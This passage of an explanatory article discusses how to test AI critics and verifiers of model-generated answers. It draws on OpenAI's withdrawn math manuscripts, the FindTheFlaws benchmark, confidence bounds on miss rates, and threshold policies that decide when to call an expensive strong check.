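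The announcement doesn't describe any check for the other papers. But OpenAI did warn in a note in the collection that results without Lean proofs might contain errors and that the level of verification varied, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

A complete Lean proof of the faulty argument should have failed to compile, so the sign error was probably in something Lean hadn't checked. It's also unclear from the announcement whether a language-model critic had approved the papers. We therefore can't treat the withdrawals as a failure of Lean or use them to estimate a critic's false acceptance rate.

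The withdrawals do show how one unchecked error can spread. Other papers in the release also build on each other. For example, a 62-page proof about a variant of Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new results from the collection. The original problem, settled in 1970, was whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in integers, and the variant asks the same about fractions. Four papers cite the collection's proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. That proof is a much safer foundation, because the statement of its Lean version is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check.

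By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 papers, but that figure includes only the fatal errors found in four days, in a collection that includes a 199-page paper, so it isn't an error rate. A reader deciding whether to rely on one paper needs to know which check that paper passed and which of its theorems the check covered.

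### Verdicts and reasons

Testing a critic requires answers with known flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026) contains five collections of such answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts confirmed that a solution was correct or described what was wrong with it. The researchers then asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to judge whether a solution was correct and, if it wasn't, to identify the error.

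The table gives the best model's result on each task, so the two figures in a row may come from different models. The verdict score is F1, calculated here for accepting correct solutions.

| Material | Verdict score (out of 100) | Flawed items where the model found the experts' error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions chosen to be hard for models | 93.7 | 80.4% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 79.9 | 69.1% |
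| Problems that apply mathematical and scientific theorems | 87.2 | 87.4% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 97.0 | 76.8% |
| Arguments that judge the program correctly but for the wrong reasons | not applicable | 40.1% |

F1 can make a lenient critic look good. Half of the science solutions were correct, so a critic that accepted all of them would have scored 66.7. The best model's 79.9 is less impressive against that baseline. A developer choosing a critic should also ask for its false acceptance rate.

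The last row covers cases where the conclusion shows no sign of a problem. Models did badly there, and the human experts did worse, matching the recorded error only 26.4% of the time. Experts can reasonably describe the same flaw in different ways, which may explain part of the difficulty.

A model that scored well on verdicts also couldn't necessarily explain what was wrong with a solution. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at identifying the errors. A critic that rejects wrong answers for the wrong reasons may fail on a new kind of problem, and its reports may lead the proposer to revise the wrong step.

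When o3 was given both a correct and a flawed solution to each science question, it found the recorded first error in 78.5% of cases. The best model given only the flawed solution found it in 69.1%. So the models missed some errors that at least one of them could recognise when also given a correct solution.

These scores also have limits. A Claude model judged whether each description matched the experts', and it may have favoured certain styles of explanation. The medical errors came from models' own answers, but people or models deliberately introduced many of the others. Recchia and colleagues warn that this mix may differ from the errors a critic would encounter in practice.

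### Real errors, planted errors and omissions

Planted errors are convenient for testing a critic because the tester knows exactly where they are, but they can be too easy to catch. If someone changes a plus sign to a minus sign in a finished proof and leaves the rest alone, the next line no longer follows, and a critic can spot the conflict. A proposer that makes the same mistake while writing will usually carry it through the later lines, so to make a planted error realistic, the tester has to rework everything after it.

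Real errors avoid this problem, but someone has to find them first. A collection of known errors will contain too few subtle ones, because people are less likely to notice them. A good test therefore uses both real and artificial errors and reports the results for each separately.

A test of a critic needs to include omissions as well as contradictions. Handschuh and colleagues tested a critic built on gpt-oss:20b, a small downloadable model from OpenAI, on 20 proposed changes to sets of rules. Each change came with a written rationale and a list of the decisions it would alter. In ten cases, the researchers planted a decision that contradicted the rationale. The critic reviewed every case three times. It found the contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews of those ten cases and raised no objection in 29 of 30 reviews of the clean cases.

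The critic did well, but the texts were short and the contradictions were obvious. In a separate test, models reviewing a set of rules almost always found contradictions, but they found a missing rule in only 3 of 10 reviews of a 64-rule set. They never found the missing rule when the same kind of policy was written as ordinary code or as a prompt. To notice a missing rule, like a missing case in a proof, the critic has to know what should be there.

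A test made up only of contradictions can therefore greatly underestimate how many errors a critic misses. Suppose a critic misses 3% of contradictions and 70% of omissions. If real errors are split evenly between the two, it misses about 37% of them, over ten times the rate measured by the test.

### How many errors a test needs

Even a perfect score on 30 planted errors leaves room for a fairly high miss rate. If a critic misses a share *m* of errors, independently each time, its chance of catching all *n* errors in a test is

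(1 − *m*)ⁿ

A critic that misses 9.5% of errors has a 0.905³⁰, or about 5%, chance of catching all 30 errors in a test. A perfect score on that test therefore shows only, at 95% confidence, that the critic's miss rate is below about 10%. For a test with *n* errors, all caught, this upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
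|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The pilot by Handschuh and colleagues gives weaker evidence than a test on 30 separate errors would. The critic missed the contradiction in one of its 30 reviews, which alone raises the upper limit on its miss rate to about 15%. More importantly, those reviews covered only ten contradictions. If the critic tends to give the same verdict each time it rereads a case, the test is closer to a sample of ten, for which even a perfect score leaves an upper limit of 26%. Testing whether the critic catches other mistakes requires new errors, because repeated reviews only show whether it is consistent.

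These limits apply only to the kinds of errors and the proposer used in the test. A critic that caught 3,000 planted sign errors could still miss every omission. Zhou and colleagues showed that a critic can catch most of a weak model's mistakes but miss most of a strong model's, so a developer who upgrades the proposer needs to test the critic again.

A practical test could work like this:

1. Collect recent drafts from the current proposer, on the kinds of problems the system will face, and have experts or another strong check label them.
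2. Add planted errors of each important kind, including missing cases and missing assumptions. Include a correct version of each item, so that a critic can't do well by rejecting everything.
3. Run the critic with the same prompt, tools and number of attempts as in the real system.
4. Report false acceptances and false rejections for each kind of error, with confidence limits, and check whether the critic identified the actual fault.
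5. Once the system is in use, send a random sample of accepted answers to the strong check.

The last step measures precision directly because it checks the answers people rely on. It is also the only step whose results stay current when the questions or the proposer change. Auditing only the answers that look suspicious would miss mistakes that are stated confidently.

### Using strong checks where they matter most

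A strong check on every answer would avoid most false security, but experts and formal proofs are expensive. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (ICML 2026), Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues work out when a system can skip the strong check. The weak verifier scores each answer from 0 to 1. The system accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower threshold, and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

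This two-threshold policy is optimal if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, and so on. A simplified version of the argument compares three costs. Let a strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost *A*, and rejecting a correct one cost *B*. For an answer with score *w*, the expected costs are:

- accept: *A*(1 − *w*)
- reject: *Bw*
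- use the strong check: 1

The system should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If *A* is 20 and *B* is 5, it should accept an answer whose probability of being correct is above 0.95, reject one below 0.20, and run the strong check on everything in between. If a wrong answer becomes five times as harmful, the upper threshold rises to 0.99. The riskier use in the first table would therefore need more strong checks, even with the same critic.

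A weak verifier's scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. This happens, for example, if 60% of answers are correct and the verifier gives every answer a score of 0.6. The policy reduces the number of strong checks only if many scores are close to 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

Real scores often aren't calibrated, so the researchers also developed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The developer sets a target for the false acceptance rate, α, and one for the false rejection rate. For each answer, the algorithm does the following:

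1. It gets a score from the weak verifier.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, it uses the strong verifier and follows the verdict.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, it usually accepts or rejects the answer straight away. With a small probability, it uses the strong verifier anyway and follows that verdict.
4. After each strong check, it adjusts the thresholds. A wrong answer with a score above the upper threshold raises that threshold, and a wrong answer below it lowers the threshold slightly. Correct answers adjust the lower threshold in a similar way.

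The algorithm sizes its adjustments so that they balance when a share α of wrong answers scores above the upper threshold. It gives rare checks more weight to make up for the answers it didn't check.

Without the random checks in step 3, the algorithm would have no strong verdicts on the answers it had accepted, so it could not detect that a threshold was too low and was letting wrong answers through.

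### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin, with high probability, whatever the questions, the proposer or the weak verifier. The margin shrinks as the algorithm sees more answers. For false acceptances, it depends on the number of wrong answers so far, *N*, and on the smallest probability of a random check, *q*. Its largest term is usually

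√(2 ln(4/δ) / (*Nq*))

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With *q* at 10% and δ at 5%, this term alone is about 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers, and about 3 points after 100,000. The proof therefore promises little to a system that handles a few hundred answers, although the error rates may settle much sooner in practice. In the experiments, with both targets at 15%, the running averages came close to them.

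The guarantee also covers the false acceptance rate, not precision. If only 10% of drafts are correct, and the policy accepts 15% of wrong drafts and 85% of correct ones, 39% of the accepted answers are correct. A developer who wants reliable answers to hard questions has to set a much lower target for the false acceptance rate.

Finally, the guarantee is an average over all answers. If 70% of the wrong answers are to routine questions and 30% to hard ones, an overall false acceptance rate of 15% could mean 3% on routine questions and 43% on hard ones. People who mostly ask hard questions would get much less protection than the average suggests. The researchers acknowledge this limit and leave question-dependent thresholds for later work.

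### How many checks it saved

The researchers tried the policy on small Sudoku puzzles, where the model proposed one digit at a time and a single wrong digit could make a puzzle unsolvable. The table gives the share of puzzles solved and the average number of strong checks. Each target applied to both error rates.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
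| Two thresholds, 1% target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 5% target | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two thresholds, 10% target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Two thresholds, 30% target | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 1% target, the policy used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest problems from the MATH collection, where the weak scores were less decisive and where a developer would probably most want to save checks. On those problems, the policy reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks when every answer got a strong check.

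The policy also needs a strong verifier that is nearly always right and returns its verdicts soon enough to guide the next decisions. The algorithm treats those verdicts as true, so it can't correct for an expert's mistakes or a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended problem. Sudoku easily meets both requirements. Research mathematics is harder because a referee may need weeks, and a forecast about 2035 can't be strongly verified until then.

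A single weak verifier may also become overconfident on harder questions. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) therefore lets the system choose among several verifiers, each with its own thresholds. The system favours verifiers that have cost little and agreed with the strong verifier, and it combines their scores with how often the proposer's other answers to the same question agree. On mathematics, logic and factual questions, this was more accurate and cost less than the original policy with either of the two weak verifiers tested.

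Their version handles random checks of accepted answers differently. It uses the strong verifier's verdict to adjust the thresholds but doesn't reverse the acceptance, so an answer that the check has just found wrong still counts as accepted. In a system that people rely on, the developer should withdraw that answer and tell anyone who has already used it.
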